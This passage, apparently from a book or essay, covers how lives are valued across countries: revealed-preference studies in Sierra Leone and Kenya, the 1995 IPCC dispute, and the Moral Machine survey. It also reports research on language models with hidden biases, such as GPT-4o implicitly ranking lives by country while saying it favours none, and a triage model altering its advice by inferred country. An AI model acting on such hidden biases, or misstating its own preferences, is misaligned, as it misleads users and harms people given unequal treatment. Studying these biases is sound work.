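| Helicopter | $70–80 | 12 minutes | 18.41 |

Most studies of this kind look at workers in dangerous jobs, who may have taken those jobs because they mind danger less than other people do. In Freetown, anyone who wants to fly has to make the crossing between the city and the airport, including cautious people.

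To see how a crossing implies a value of life, take a traveller whose time is worth $10 an hour and who is choosing between the ferry and a $40 water taxi. The water taxi costs $38 more, but it saves 65 minutes, worth about $11, so the real extra cost is about $27. It also lowers the risk of death by 1.88 in 100,000:

$27 ÷ (1.88/100,000) ≈ $1.4 million

If this traveller takes the water taxi, their VSL is at least $1.4 million, and if they take the ferry, it is less. For someone whose time is worth $30 an hour, the threshold drops to about $290,000. For someone whose time is worth more than roughly $35 an hour, the water taxi is cheaper overall as well as safer, so we can't infer how much they value safety from their choice to take it.

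León and Miguel valued each traveller's time at their hourly wage and fitted a version of the logit formula in which the weights can vary from person to person. They also accounted for travellers' ratings of each option's comfort, noise, crowding, location and clientele. The average VSL was $577,000 for African travellers and $924,000 for the others, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The 95 per cent intervals overlap, running from about $398,000 to $1.14 million for Africans and from $685,000 to $1.26 million for non-Africans. Without the ratings, the African figure would have been only $295,000.

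The calculation assumes that travellers knew the risks in the table. Most knew the helicopter was the most dangerous option, but 60 per cent thought the ferry was the safest and only 7 per cent thought the water taxi was. Among ferry passengers, 84 per cent gave safety as a reason for their choice. The model treats them as accepting extra danger to save money, but most of them believed the ferry was both the safest boat and the cheapest.

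León and Miguel reply that the estimate for Sierra Leoneans, who had probably heard more about the accidents, was not significantly different from the estimate for other Africans. Leaving out people's first trips also changed little. But local people could easily share the mistake about the ferry. It isn't certain that they were mistaken, since the water taxi's record includes only one fatal accident, which killed five people. A second one like it would have made the water taxi look more dangerous than the ferry.

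These travellers were also rich. The Africans among them earned $62,360 a year on average, more than the median American household. León and Miguel used the travellers' VSL to assess a proposed new airport that could be reached by road. It would cost $312 million and save about nine lives a year, a benefit they valued at roughly $60 million in total. Using passengers' own valuations makes sense for a project that protects passengers. León and Miguel also suggest that the preferences of African elites may matter to policymakers because elites have disproportionate political influence. That influence makes officials more likely to listen to elites, but it doesn't justify their doing so.

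### Walking to cleaner water

*Spring Cleaning* (Kremer, Leino and colleagues, 2011) studied people with far less money, in rural western Kenya. A charity was sealing springs in concrete so that clean water would flow from a pipe instead of seeping out where people and animals could foul it. It couldn't protect every spring at once, so a random draw determined which of the 184 came first. Protection reduced faecal bacteria by 66 per cent at the spring but by only 24 per cent in people's homes, probably because the water was contaminated again while people carried and stored it. Even so, diarrhoea among young children fell by a quarter.

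The water was free, but people had to walk to collect it. In 2007 the researchers asked households which sources they could use, how far away each one was, and how many trips they had made to each in the past week. In the simplest model, protecting a spring had a weight of 0.51 and each minute of the round trip had a weight of −0.055, so people would walk about nine extra minutes for protected water. However, households reported different walking times from one survey to the next, and such errors make walking look like less of a burden than it is. Kremer and colleagues corrected the weight on each minute to −0.145, which means people would walk only about three and a half extra minutes. Using a model that let preferences vary between households, they estimated that the average household valued a year of protection at 32.4 eight-hour days of walking.

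Converting days into dollars requires a monetary value for people's time. The researchers asked 104 people how many extra minutes they would walk to a protected spring and how much they would pay for one. Dividing the money by the minutes valued an eight-hour day at 8.8 cents, about 7 per cent of what casual farm work paid. At that rate, a year of protection was worth $2.96 to the average household.

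The value of a child's life takes three more steps. Protection prevented about 3.2 cases of diarrhoea per household each year, so households gave up about 10.1 days of walking for each case avoided. Kremer and colleagues assumed that deaths fall in proportion to cases, at about 1.16 deaths per 1,000 cases, which makes 8,742 days for each death avoided. Then:

8,742 days × $0.088 ≈ $769

They call this an upper bound because people may also have liked protected springs for reasons unrelated to diarrhoea, such as clearer water. The bound holds only if households understood the link between the spring and their children's health.

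Kremer and colleagues also asked people directly what they would pay. The average answer was $17.64 a year, six times the value implied by walking. Answers depended heavily on the first amount mentioned. People first asked about 500 shillings were willing to pay almost twice as much as those first asked about 250. When they asked people to rank their water sources and analyzed the rankings with the walking model, they got an estimate of $4.96.

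The estimate from behaviour also depends on what people say, because its dollar value for time came from hypothetical questions. If an hour of walking is worth a quarter of the local wage, the value of preventing a child's death rises to $2,715. At the full wage it would be about $11,000, and a year of protection would be worth about $41, more than double what people said they would pay. Kremer and colleagues had good reasons to use a low value for time, since paid work was often far away or unavailable and mostly women and children fetched the water. Still, the dollar figure depends more on the value given to time than on what the researchers observed at the springs. Measured in time, households gave up the equivalent of 35 working years to prevent one child's death, which suggests they were not indifferent to it.

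### Why the figures are so far apart

Lack of cash and mistaken beliefs are the usual explanations for low values like these. Killeen (2026), in *Essays in Development Economics*, designed an experiment to address both among motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi, few of whom wear helmets. Some passengers, chosen at random, received estimates of the risk of dying on a motorcycle and were told that a helmet cuts that risk by 42 per cent. Others were told 70 per cent, since experts disagree about the size of the reduction, and a third group was told neither figure. Passengers then estimated the chance that a helmet would save their own life. Finally, they chose between a free helmet and various sums of cash, so they didn't need to have any money to choose the helmet.

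Hearing the 42 per cent figure lowered passengers' average estimate of that chance from 2.22 to 1.41 per cent, and they valued the helmet at $3 less. Dividing $3 by the 0.81 percentage point drop gives a VSL of about $370. Killeen's full analysis, which uses all the groups, gives $523, with a 95 per cent interval from $214 to $1,043.

The table compares these results with the stated VSL of about $78,600 from the survey in Ghana and Kenya. All figures are in dollars adjusted for local prices. The spring study used ordinary dollars, so its row is a rough conversion based on the price difference in the 2019 survey.

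| Whose choices | Evidence | Value of a statistical life |
|---|---|---|
| African airport travellers (León and Miguel) | Transport they took | $577,000 |
| Poor adults in Ghana and Kenya (Redfern and colleagues) | Stated willingness to pay | $78,600 |
| Rural Kenyan households, for a child (Kremer and colleagues) | Walking for water | about $1,800 to $6,200 |
| Motorcycle-taxi passengers in Nairobi (Killeen) | Helmet or cash | $523 |

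Income explains some of the differences. The airport travellers valued a life at about nine times their yearly earnings, while the survey respondents' stated figure was about 105 times their yearly consumption of $751, in the same adjusted dollars. Relative to earnings or consumption, the survey figure is unusually high and the airport figure is much closer to those from the other studies of behaviour. Killeen argues that money matters so much more to people with less of it that this alone can account for the gap between Nairobi and the airport. The evidence on income is mixed, though. Among Killeen's passengers, a person with 10 per cent more income had a VSL at least 11 per cent higher, while among the airport travellers the difference was less than half of 1 per cent.

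Lack of cash is a separate problem from low income. Li points out that two people with the same lifetime income may show different VSLs if only one of them can borrow. But the passengers in Nairobi needed no cash, and the households in western Kenya spent time rather than money, so lack of cash can't be the main reason their figures are so low.

Ignorance of the risk is a better explanation at the springs. Households' opinions of how clean each source was were barely correlated (0.12) with the bacteria in it. A parent would also struggle to notice the benefit of protection, which might be four bouts of diarrhoea a year instead of five. But households with an extra year's experience of a protected spring did not value it more than others did, and neither did people who could name dirty water as a cause of diarrhoea.

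Giving too much weight to the present may also make people walk less than they themselves would think wise, since the walk to a better spring is tiring today, while the illness it prevents is uncertain and in the future. The survey in Ghana and Kenya had the opposite problem, because respondents could easily promise money they would never have to pay, and could spread the imaginary payment over ten years.

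The size of the risk may have more influence than any of this. Switching from the ferry to the water taxi changes the risk of death by about 2 in 100,000. The medicine in the survey changed it by 5 in 1,000, and passengers in Nairobi thought a helmet would change it by 14 to 22 in 1,000. If people respond only weakly to the size of the risk, as the scope tests in Ghana and Kenya suggested, very small risks will produce very large VSLs and larger risks will produce small ones, however much people value their lives. The three adult VSLs do fall as the change in risk grows. The airport travellers were also far richer than the others, so this pattern doesn't prove that the size of the risk is responsible, but it gives a reason not to read the table as a ranking of how much each group values life.

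Hypothetical bias presumably adds to the gap between $523 and $78,600, but it is too small to explain all of it. In the experiments that Carson reviewed, imagined payments were typically only about a third higher than real ones.

### When a choice is not one to copy

Behaviour can be a misleading guide to what people value, though economists often treat it as the truth and survey answers as an imperfect guide to it. At the springs, each additional child under three made a household slightly less willing to walk for clean water, even though young children gain the most from it. The likely reason is that walking is harder for someone who is carrying a toddler or has left one at home. An official who looked only at which spring people used might conclude that parents of small children care less about clean water than other people do.

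Mistaken beliefs are a stronger reason not to copy a choice. If an official inferred from the ferry passengers' choices that Sierra Leoneans will accept danger to save money, most of those passengers would disagree. Killeen found that beliefs about risk also change for irrelevant reasons. People interviewed on a rainy day thought motorcycles were twice as dangerous as people interviewed on other days did. People who rode often faced more danger but didn't think their risk was any higher. When Killeen applied two common methods that assume people know the true risks, both gave answers outside the range that the experiment supported.

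Some beliefs are hard to separate from values. León and Miguel asked travellers how much control they had over their lives, and the more fatalistic travellers showed a slightly lower VSL. Someone who thinks the day of their death is already fixed has no reason to pay for a safer boat, however much they want to live. Whether to correct for such a belief is as much a question of respect as of statistics, because many people would regard the belief as part of their religion.

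The person choosing may also not be the person at risk. Children who might die of diarrhoea do not decide where their household gets its water. Kremer and colleagues calculate that a planner who used households' own valuations would protect far fewer springs than one who used the valuations common in public health. They call the second planner "paternalistic" for convenience, but note that such a planner may reasonably give children more weight than their households do and count the neighbours who would otherwise catch the disease.

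These problems don't justify ignoring behaviour whenever it is inconvenient. Killeen gave people information and removed the need for cash, and they still placed a low value on a helmet. The simplest explanation is that they had better uses for the money. A poor passenger who takes the cash to buy food may be choosing well. But that choice shows how the passenger should spend a small sum of their own, and a donor or government usually faces a different decision. Killeen argues that when an agency decides whom to help with money already set aside for health, the recipients give up no food or school fees, so applying their VSL would undervalue the help. Killeen also warns against using the figure for treatments that greatly reduce the risk of death, such as HIV drugs.

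GiveWell seems to have expected little from this kind of evidence. When it paid for a review of revealed-preference research in January 2025, it estimated a 5 per cent chance that the review would change its ratio of lives to income by more than half. Taken at face value, the studies of springs and helmets would change that ratio by much more than half.

### Clicks as evidence of what users want

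Technology companies have more data on real choices than any economist. They record what people click on, how long they stay and whether they come back. They treat this engagement as a revealed preference and train AI systems to produce more of whatever keeps people engaged. The ranking algorithm of a social media feed, for example, predicts how likely a user is to like, share or reply to each post, and puts the posts with the highest scores at the top.

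Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether the posts chosen this way were the ones people wanted. In February 2023 they collected the posts that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest for each of several hundred users, and the most recent posts from the accounts that user followed. The users then said how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

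Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection to the chronological feed, but not for political posts. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to the other political side, which left readers feeling worse about that side. Re-ranking the posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility, but people tended to rate posts from their own side more highly, so the new ranking risked showing them fewer opposing views.

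The audit avoids some weaknesses of the surveys about life and death because users judged real posts, which is much easier than pricing an imaginary medicine. Users may still have wanted to seem more high-minded than they are, but engagement is a poor standard for correcting their answers. A person can reply to a post because it is infuriating, and has to open a link before finding out whether it was worth reading. Any effect on the reader's mood or opinion of their neighbours comes after the click. Hostile posts also affect the people they attack, and a reader's clicks don't show what those people would prefer.

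Stated and revealed preferences also differ over self-driving cars. People approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others, but would rather not buy one. They are judging a rule for everyone when they say what they approve of and protecting their own families when they choose a car, so neither preference is simply the truer one.

The same problems would arise in the X-ray clinic if its software learned from patients' behaviour. Suppose the developers noted which patients came back for further tests and raised the referral threshold for groups who rarely did. Patients who live far away would return less often because of the bus fare, and the program would learn to refer fewer of them, as though they cared less about having tuberculosis. Kremer and colleagues could avoid a similar error because they measured how far each household had to walk. Few usage logs include comparable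 information about how much money, time or effort a choice took, or what else the user could have done.

Developers could make better use of behaviour by adapting Killeen's design. They could tell a random half of patients how often the program misses a case, then offer all patients a choice between a second reading by a doctor and a small cash payment. Comparing the two groups would show how much patients value accuracy once they know the program's miss rate, without assuming they already knew it. But even a small payment may matter a great deal to these patients, which could still affect their choices.

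## Valuing lives in countries with different incomes

Most poor countries have no study of how their people value safety, whether from surveys or behaviour. *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe, 2019) found only 26 VSL studies in low- and middle-income countries. Two covered African countries, and none came from the poorest income group. A health ministry that needs a figure therefore usually borrows one from a rich country and reduces it to allow for lower incomes.

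### Extrapolating from rich countries

The size of the reduction depends on the income elasticity of VSL, written e, which is the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1 per cent. Analysts pick a base country with good data and calculate:

VSL_target = VSL_base × (income_target ÷ income_base)^e

Suppose the base VSL is $10 million in a country where people earn $60,000 a year, and people in the target country earn $1,500, a fortieth as much. If e is 1, VSL falls in step with income, to $250,000. If e is 1.5, it falls much further:

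$10,000,000 × (1,500 ÷ 60,000)^1.5 ≈ $39,500

The table adds a lower elasticity and shows what each one implies about a person in the poorer country.

| Income elasticity | VSL | VSL as a multiple of yearly income | Payment for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $1,580,000 | about 1,050 | $1,580 |
| 1 | $250,000 | 167 | $250 |
| 1.5 | $39,500 | 26 | $39.50 |

The first row is hard to believe, because someone earning $1,500 can't easily spend more than a year's income to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk. The other two rows are plausible. At an elasticity of 1, people in the two countries give up the same share of their income, a sixth, for the same cut in risk. An elasticity above 1 means poorer people give up a smaller share, which makes sense if food and rent leave them little to spare.

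Economists disagree about the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life (VSL). Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, estimate it at about 1 outside the United States and propose that other countries start from an American VSL. Robinson and colleagues prefer 1.5, but also offer two simpler options, which set VSL at 100 or 160 times national income per head. The larger multiple is close to the American ratio of VSL to income per head, so using it amounts to assuming an elasticity of 1.

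Redfern and colleagues checked these options against their survey in Ghana and Kenya, where respondents' stated VSL was about $78,600. At their incomes, an elasticity of 1.5 predicts about $14,000, and the two multiples predict $76,000 and $121,000. Redfern and colleagues describe the survey's figure as over double their preferred prediction, but it is more than five times as high. It is also close to the smaller multiple's prediction and well below the larger one's. The survey is therefore evidence against an elasticity of 1.5, but it doesn't show that every extrapolation is too low. Starting from the same American figures, an elasticity of 1.1 would have predicted the result almost exactly. The studies of springs and helmets in Kenya found much lower values, which point to an elasticity above 1.5.

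The formula cannot match the result for African airport travellers in Sierra Leone at any elasticity. They earned $62,360 a year, slightly more than the base income in the example, so the formula gives them a VSL of over $10 million. Their choices of transport implied a VSL of only $577,000. Either the study is wrong or something besides income, missing from the formula, makes a very large difference.

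An older rule doesn't use VSL. Under guidance from the World Health Organization (WHO), a programme is cost-effective if it saves a year of life for one to three times GDP per head. Many researchers follow this guidance, although the WHO has tried to distance itself from the threshold. Redfern and colleagues argue that the rule undervalues health. They divided each VSL by the years the respondent could expect to live, and found that a year of life was worth 3.9 to 5.3 times what respondents consumed in a year.

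This comparison uses two different measures of income, because the WHO rule is based on a country's average income and the survey covered much poorer people. Respondents consumed about $329 a year and valued a year of life at roughly $1,300 to $1,700, or about four to five times their consumption. Average incomes were about $1,970 in Kenya and $2,170 in Ghana, so even the bottom of the WHO range is higher than these households' valuations. Two studies in Tanzania and Burkina Faso are better evidence for the argument, because Redfern and colleagues report the studies' results as 3.5 to 6 times GDP per head.

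Bojke, Costa-Font and colleagues have developed an interim protocol for estimating VSL in the WHO's member states, which builds on the 2019 guidance and still extrapolates using national income per head. Robinson and colleagues concede that any such method rests on "assumptions of uncertain validity". They recommend that analysts repeat each calculation with a standard set of alternative values, to see whether the conclusion changes.

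### The 1995 dispute

In 1995, valuing lives by willingness to pay caused a diplomatic dispute. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, was preparing a chapter on the economic damage from global warming. The economists whose work it reviewed had valued deaths in rich countries far more highly than deaths in poor ones. The Independent reported that one Western life counted the same as 15 lives elsewhere, while a protest letter circulated by the Global Commons Institute, a British campaign group, gave the ratio as 10 to 1.

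The ratio affected the estimated cost of doing nothing, which governments would compare with the cost of cutting emissions. According to Down To Earth, an Indian environmental magazine, the report accepted that warming would kill many more people in poorer countries but assigned a disproportionate share of the damage to rich countries with 20 per cent of the world's population. Aubrey Meyer, the institute's director, said that placing low values on most people's lives seemed to endorse "the economics of genocide".

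Meyer alerted developing countries before the first conference of the UN climate convention, in April 1995. The Indian delegation called the analysis "absurd and discriminatory", according to Global Dashboard's *How much is a life worth?*, and a group of scientists wrote to *Nature* asking the IPCC to drop the chapter. Cuba also rejected the text.

David Pearce, who led the chapter, told Times Higher Education that its critics did not understand its method. Richard Tol, a lead author of one section, said the IPCC's job was to review the literature, "and the literature is largely silent". New Scientist's *Global row over value of human life* (1995) reported another defence, that the chapter contained plenty to justify action and that its authors weren't allowed to recommend policies.

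Willingness to pay is easier to defend when people are paying for their own safety. Suppose a village whose residents have a VSL of $39,500 could build a flood wall that would cost each of them $100 and cut each person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000. Each would pay at most $39.50 for that reduction in risk. An official who used the American VSL would build the wall anyway, with money the residents would rather spend on food or school fees.

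Climate change is different because the people who cause the risk and the people who bear it live largely in different countries. *Philosophy protects the climate* (Broome, 2025) describes it as an injustice in which mostly rich people emit greenhouse gases for their own benefit and harm mostly poor people who have contributed little. If those people are entitled to be free of the harm, it is better to ask how much compensation they would accept for bearing it than how much they would pay to avoid it. Their income limits what they can pay, but not what they could demand.

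Meyer also objected on technical grounds that the damage estimates assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's emissions forecasts assumed they would grow. If income in the example's poorer country grew by 4 per cent a year for fifty years, it would rise from $1,500 to about $10,700. At an elasticity of 1.5, VSL would rise from $39,500 to roughly $750,000. An economist who applied today's VSL to deaths in fifty years' time would therefore undervalue them by a factor of about 19, even by the standard of willingness to pay.

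Developing countries blocked the report, and it came out six months late. According to Global Dashboard, the authors had to redo their analysis. According to Times Higher Education, they changed the summary to acknowledge that giving every life the same value would have reversed their conclusion. *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change* (Meyer and Cooper, 1995) presents the objectors' own figures. Tol and Samuel Fankhauser, another economist who had estimated the damage, commented extensively on it before publication.

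In 2001, the IPCC returned to the problem and recommended that studies putting a monetary value on life use the world's average income per head for everyone, so as "to treat all human beings as equal" (IPCC, 2007). Published estimates of the total value of lives lost to climate change still ranged from about $6 billion to $88 billion in the IPCC's 2007 review.

### Equity weights and a single value

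Some economists keep the different VSLs but correct for the fact that a dollar matters more to a poor person. They use equity weights, which are multipliers that count each dollar for more when it belongs to someone with less money. A common version divides every sum by the person's income, so a dollar counts forty times as much for someone with a fortieth of the income. In the example with an elasticity of 1, this makes the two lives equal:

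$10,000,000 ÷ $60,000 ≈ 167

$250,000 ÷ $1,500 ≈ 167

With an elasticity of 1.5, it doesn't:

$39,500 ÷ $1,500 ≈ 26

The poorer life is still worth less than a sixth of the richer one, after a correction meant to remove the effect of income.

The same division matters for the X-ray program. A needless referral costs a patient about a day's wages, and VSL divided by income gives the value of a life in years of wages. If a developer sets the threshold by comparing lost wages with VSL, then with an elasticity of 1 the developer accepts the same number of needless referrals per life saved in both countries. With an elasticity of 1.5, the developer accepts less than a sixth as many in the poorer country, so the program there misses more cases of tuberculosis.

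An analyst could make the two lives count equally again by dividing each value by income raised to the power of 1.5. But if the true elasticity were 1, those weights would make the poorer life worth more than six times the richer one. An analyst who has already decided that the lives should count equally would do better to say so and use one value for both. Equity weights are more useful for other losses, such as crops and houses, where nobody expects the sums to be equal. In *From Benefit-Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2024) propose a pragmatic way for analysts to move from adding up money to estimating how well off people are.

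The case for using one value per life everywhere is that a low willingness to pay may reflect only a lack of money. Governments commonly accept this reasoning within their own countries. British safety regulators, for example, have used the same value for rich and poor people, although they doubled it for deaths from cancer. It would be strange to abandon the principle when writing a climate treaty or running an international charity.

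The main objection is that no single value per life suits every budget. A government that values a life at $1 million would spend up to $1,000 per person to cut the risk of death by 1 in 1,000. In the poorer country that is two-thirds of a year's income, and people would be right to refuse to spend that much of their own money. The objection is strong when people pay for their own protection, but weak when someone else pays or causes the danger. A company that sells one AI system in many countries is usually closer to the second case, because it chooses how often its product fails and patients are harmed when it does.

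### How language models trade lives between countries

Language models' choices also imply exchange rates between lives, though nobody set them. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues estimated these rates by giving models something like a choice experiment. Each question described two outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 or saving a child from a terminal illness, and the model had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair twenty times, reversing the order half the time because models sometimes favour one letter.

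They then gave each outcome an average appeal, μ, and a spread, σ, for how much its appeal varies. The model's probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) ÷ √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

Φ uses the bell curve to turn the difference into a probability. This formula is similar to the logit formula, and a computer again finds the values that best fit the choices.

To compare countries, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, N, and fitted a curve for each country:

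U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

Here U is the fitted appeal of saving N lives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.5 for both countries and b is 1.15 higher for the first. One life in the first country then equals N lives in the second when 0.5 × ln(N) = 1.15, which gives N ≈ 10. If the gap in b were half as large, N would be about 3. The exchange rate grows exponentially with the gap, so a fairly small bias in the choices can produce a very large ratio.

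The answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Lives in Nigeria, Pakistan and India counted for the most, and American lives for the least. This is roughly the reverse of the order that caused the dispute in 1995. Mazeika and colleagues think such values come largely from training data, because more capable models gave increasingly similar answers. They also note that a model may answer that it favours no country when asked directly.

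The fitted values predicted 92 per cent of the GPT-4o choices that the researchers had held back, compared with about 50 per cent for a simulated model that answered at random. The results barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

The most obvious criticism concerns the forced choice. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same eleven countries on two rating scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose that answer for every pair.

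Mazeika and colleagues have a partial reply. When a model has no preference, it often picks the same letter regardless of the order of the options, and averaging over both orders turns this into a 50-50 split. GPT-4o could therefore have registered as indifferent between countries even without a neutral option, but it didn't. The two results are compatible if GPT-4o has a bias that appears only when it has to choose. Such a bias would matter less in a chatbot that can decline to rank two patients than in software that has to assign the last hospital bed.

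A second problem is that the question leaves out what happens to the people in the option not chosen. A model could treat the options as news and pick the more welcome one, without assuming that anyone else dies. When one reader of the paper re-ran the experiment with those deaths spelled out in each option, GPT-4o's rate fell from about six American lives per Japanese life to fewer than two. One of the paper's authors replied that the news-like wording was deliberate, and that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to one. If GPT-4o was treating the options as news, "ten American lives for one Japanese life" poorly describes what it would do in an emergency.

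In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers depend on the task. They gave five models the same choices in isolation and as part of writing a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script. The models could reason before answering. The broad order of 50 outcomes hardly changed, so saving a life still ranked above receiving money. But for the median pair of outcomes, the ratio of their values was 2.47 times as large in one setting as in another. The value of a life relative to a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89.

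These factors compare the two most extreme of five settings, so chance alone would push them above one. The typical factor between two settings was smaller, at 1.55. The factors are also ratios of fitted appeal, which don't translate directly into numbers of lives. Even so, in a related test of how one model ranked countries, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 per cent of comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 10 per cent. The original study had mostly varied the wording or added irrelevant text, which helps to explain why it found its results so stable.

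Asking the question with no task attached doesn't solve the problem. Trhlik and colleagues found that this version was often an outlier and moved all five models' rankings towards richer countries. People's answers also depend on the question, sometimes more than the models' answers do. For example, the amount people would pay for something differs from the amount they would accept to lose it. But a person can at least explain which question better matches their situation.

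The Center for AI Safety, where several of the original researchers work, now publishes exchange rates for newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, under more than one framing. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (2026), by other researchers, examined time instead of lives. It tested how much money five models would accept for people's time in 193 countries, with offers from $1 to $25. Under one of three prompts, the result for Mistral Large 3 was $25 for every country. That was the highest offer, so it may be as poor a measure of the model's real threshold as a never-switcher's refusal is of theirs.

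Differences between countries can also affect the advice people receive. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) describes a commercial model that gave different emergency recommendations depending on the language of the prompt, even though it rated the symptoms as equally severe. The model apparently inferred the user's country from the language and adjusted its advice to the health care presumably available there. That may help someone who lives hours from an ambulance, but it could be dangerous for a migrant who describes chest pain in their first language and lives near a good hospital.

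Mazeika and colleagues suggest correcting a model's values by training it to match the votes of a citizen assembly, a group of people chosen to represent the public. In their experiment, a larger language model played all the citizens, using profiles from the US census, and six of them voted on each question. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these votes, and its agreement with the assembly's majority on political and other choices rose from 73 to 91 per cent. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

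Nobody has asked people in Nigeria, Japan or the United States how much a life in one of their countries should count relative to a life in another, and having models answer for them is a poor substitute. Khan and colleagues told five models to answer 180 opinion questions as people from particular countries would. Even with the better of two prompting methods, the models' answers differed from people's answers almost twice as much as people's answers differed between countries.

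## The Moral Machine survey on self-driving cars

The Moral Machine, a website that researchers launched in June 2016, was the largest attempt to ask people around the world whose lives a machine should save. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. It could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. By December 2017, about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million choices, according to *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018).

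The site ran a choice experiment with nine features. Visitors saw thirteen dilemmas in a session, each involving two groups of one to five characters. There were twenty types of character, including a baby, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One dilemma was completely random, and the other twelve compared the groups by gender, age, fitness, social status, species or number, with two dilemmas for each. In those twelve, the software also chose at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally.

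### Turning choices into average effects

For each feature, Awad and colleagues estimated an average effect. For age, this is the probability that people spared the younger group minus the probability that they spared the older one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people each choose between a young pedestrian and an old one. For half of them, the young pedestrian is crossing legally and the old one is jaywalking, and 90 out of 100 spare the young one. For the other half, the young pedestrian is the jaywalker, and only 60 out of 100 spare them. The same choices give an effect for age and another for obeying the law:

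Age: (90 + 60)/200 − (10 + 40)/200 = 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50

Law: (90 + 40)/200 − (10 + 60)/200 = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30

The real effect for age was 0.49, so people spared the younger group about three times in four.

An average effect gives a designer less information than a tradeoff rate, which would show how many older people respondents would let die to save one child. Averaging also hides variation between dilemmas. In the example, the effect of age is 0.80 when the young pedestrian obeys the law and only 0.20 when they don't. An effect near zero could mean either that people ignore a feature or that half of them strongly favour one side and half the other.

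### Shared preferences and three clusters of countries

Worldwide, respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured pedestrians who were crossing legally, women, fit people and people of higher status. They had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course. Despite the general preference for humans, respondents spared criminals slightly less often than dogs.

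About 490,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. These traits made little difference to their choices, and none reversed a preference. For example, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

Countries differed more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents and grouped those with similar sets of effects. Three clusters emerged:

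| Cluster | Examples | How its preferences differed |
|---|---|---|
| Western | United States, Germany, Norway | Between the other two on age and status |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan | Weaker preference for the young and for higher status |
| Southern | Latin American countries, France | Stronger preference for the young, higher status, women and the fit; weaker preference for humans over pets |

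The clusters differ mainly in how strong their preferences are. Even the countries that ranked lowest for sparing the young favoured them on average.

Some preferences correlated with national traits. People in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and people in collectivist countries had a weaker preference for sparing the young. People in countries with more economic inequality distinguished more sharply between high-status and low-status characters. The preference for sparing women was stronger where women's health and survival were better relative to men's. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, which Awad and colleagues think reflects their experience of rules that few people follow or enforce. A simpler explanation may be that some cities have few legal places to cross.

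Awad and colleagues don't claim to have found what causes these country-level correlations. They take the correlations as a sign that the data are reliable, because random clicking would not have produced a pattern that matches earlier research on culture. That is a fair argument against pure noise, but it doesn't show that the respondents were typical of their countries.

### Who answered and what the site left out

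The respondents were not sampled from a population but found the site themselves, often because someone had shared it. Most of those who gave their details were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27 per cent were women. Awad and colleagues describe the sample as close to the internet-connected population that might buy self-driving cars early, but the cars also affect pedestrians who will never buy one.

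Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries and territories into clusters, using only those with at least 100 respondents. The number of respondents in each ranged from 101 to 448,125. Guernsey, Jersey and the Isle of Man met the threshold, but Ghana, Ethiopia and Tanzania did not. On the African mainland south of the Sahara, only Angola, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa met it. IDinsight's survey was far smaller, but it drew communities at random and included people who couldn't read, so it is a much better guide to what poor households in Ghana and Kenya think.

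Awad and colleagues reweighted the US answers to match the country's population by age, gender, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. This makes the US results more credible, but weighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, such as interest in technology or moral puzzles.

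In the survey's scenarios, it was also always certain who would die and who was a child or an executive, whereas real crashes involve risk. Suppose that swerving has a 10 per cent chance of killing the one passenger, while staying on course has a 5 per cent chance of killing each of three pedestrians. Swerving causes fewer deaths on average (0.10 against 0.15), but it exposes the passenger to twice the risk that each pedestrian would face if the car stayed on course. A respondent who always saves the larger group in the survey might object to swerving here, but their answers wouldn't show it. Awad and colleagues concede that certainty is unrealistic and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. They also note that decisions about how to divide risk are more common than unavoidable deaths.

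### The option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave respondents no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this made people seem more supportive of inequality than they are. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, with samples similar to each country's population in age, gender and ethnicity. Half had to choose which of two groups a self-driving car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to "treat the lives" of the two groups equally.

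When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7 per cent would save women, but 97.9 per cent chose to treat them equally when that was an option. Equal treatment was the most popular answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. About 80 per cent chose it when the choice was between children and the elderly.

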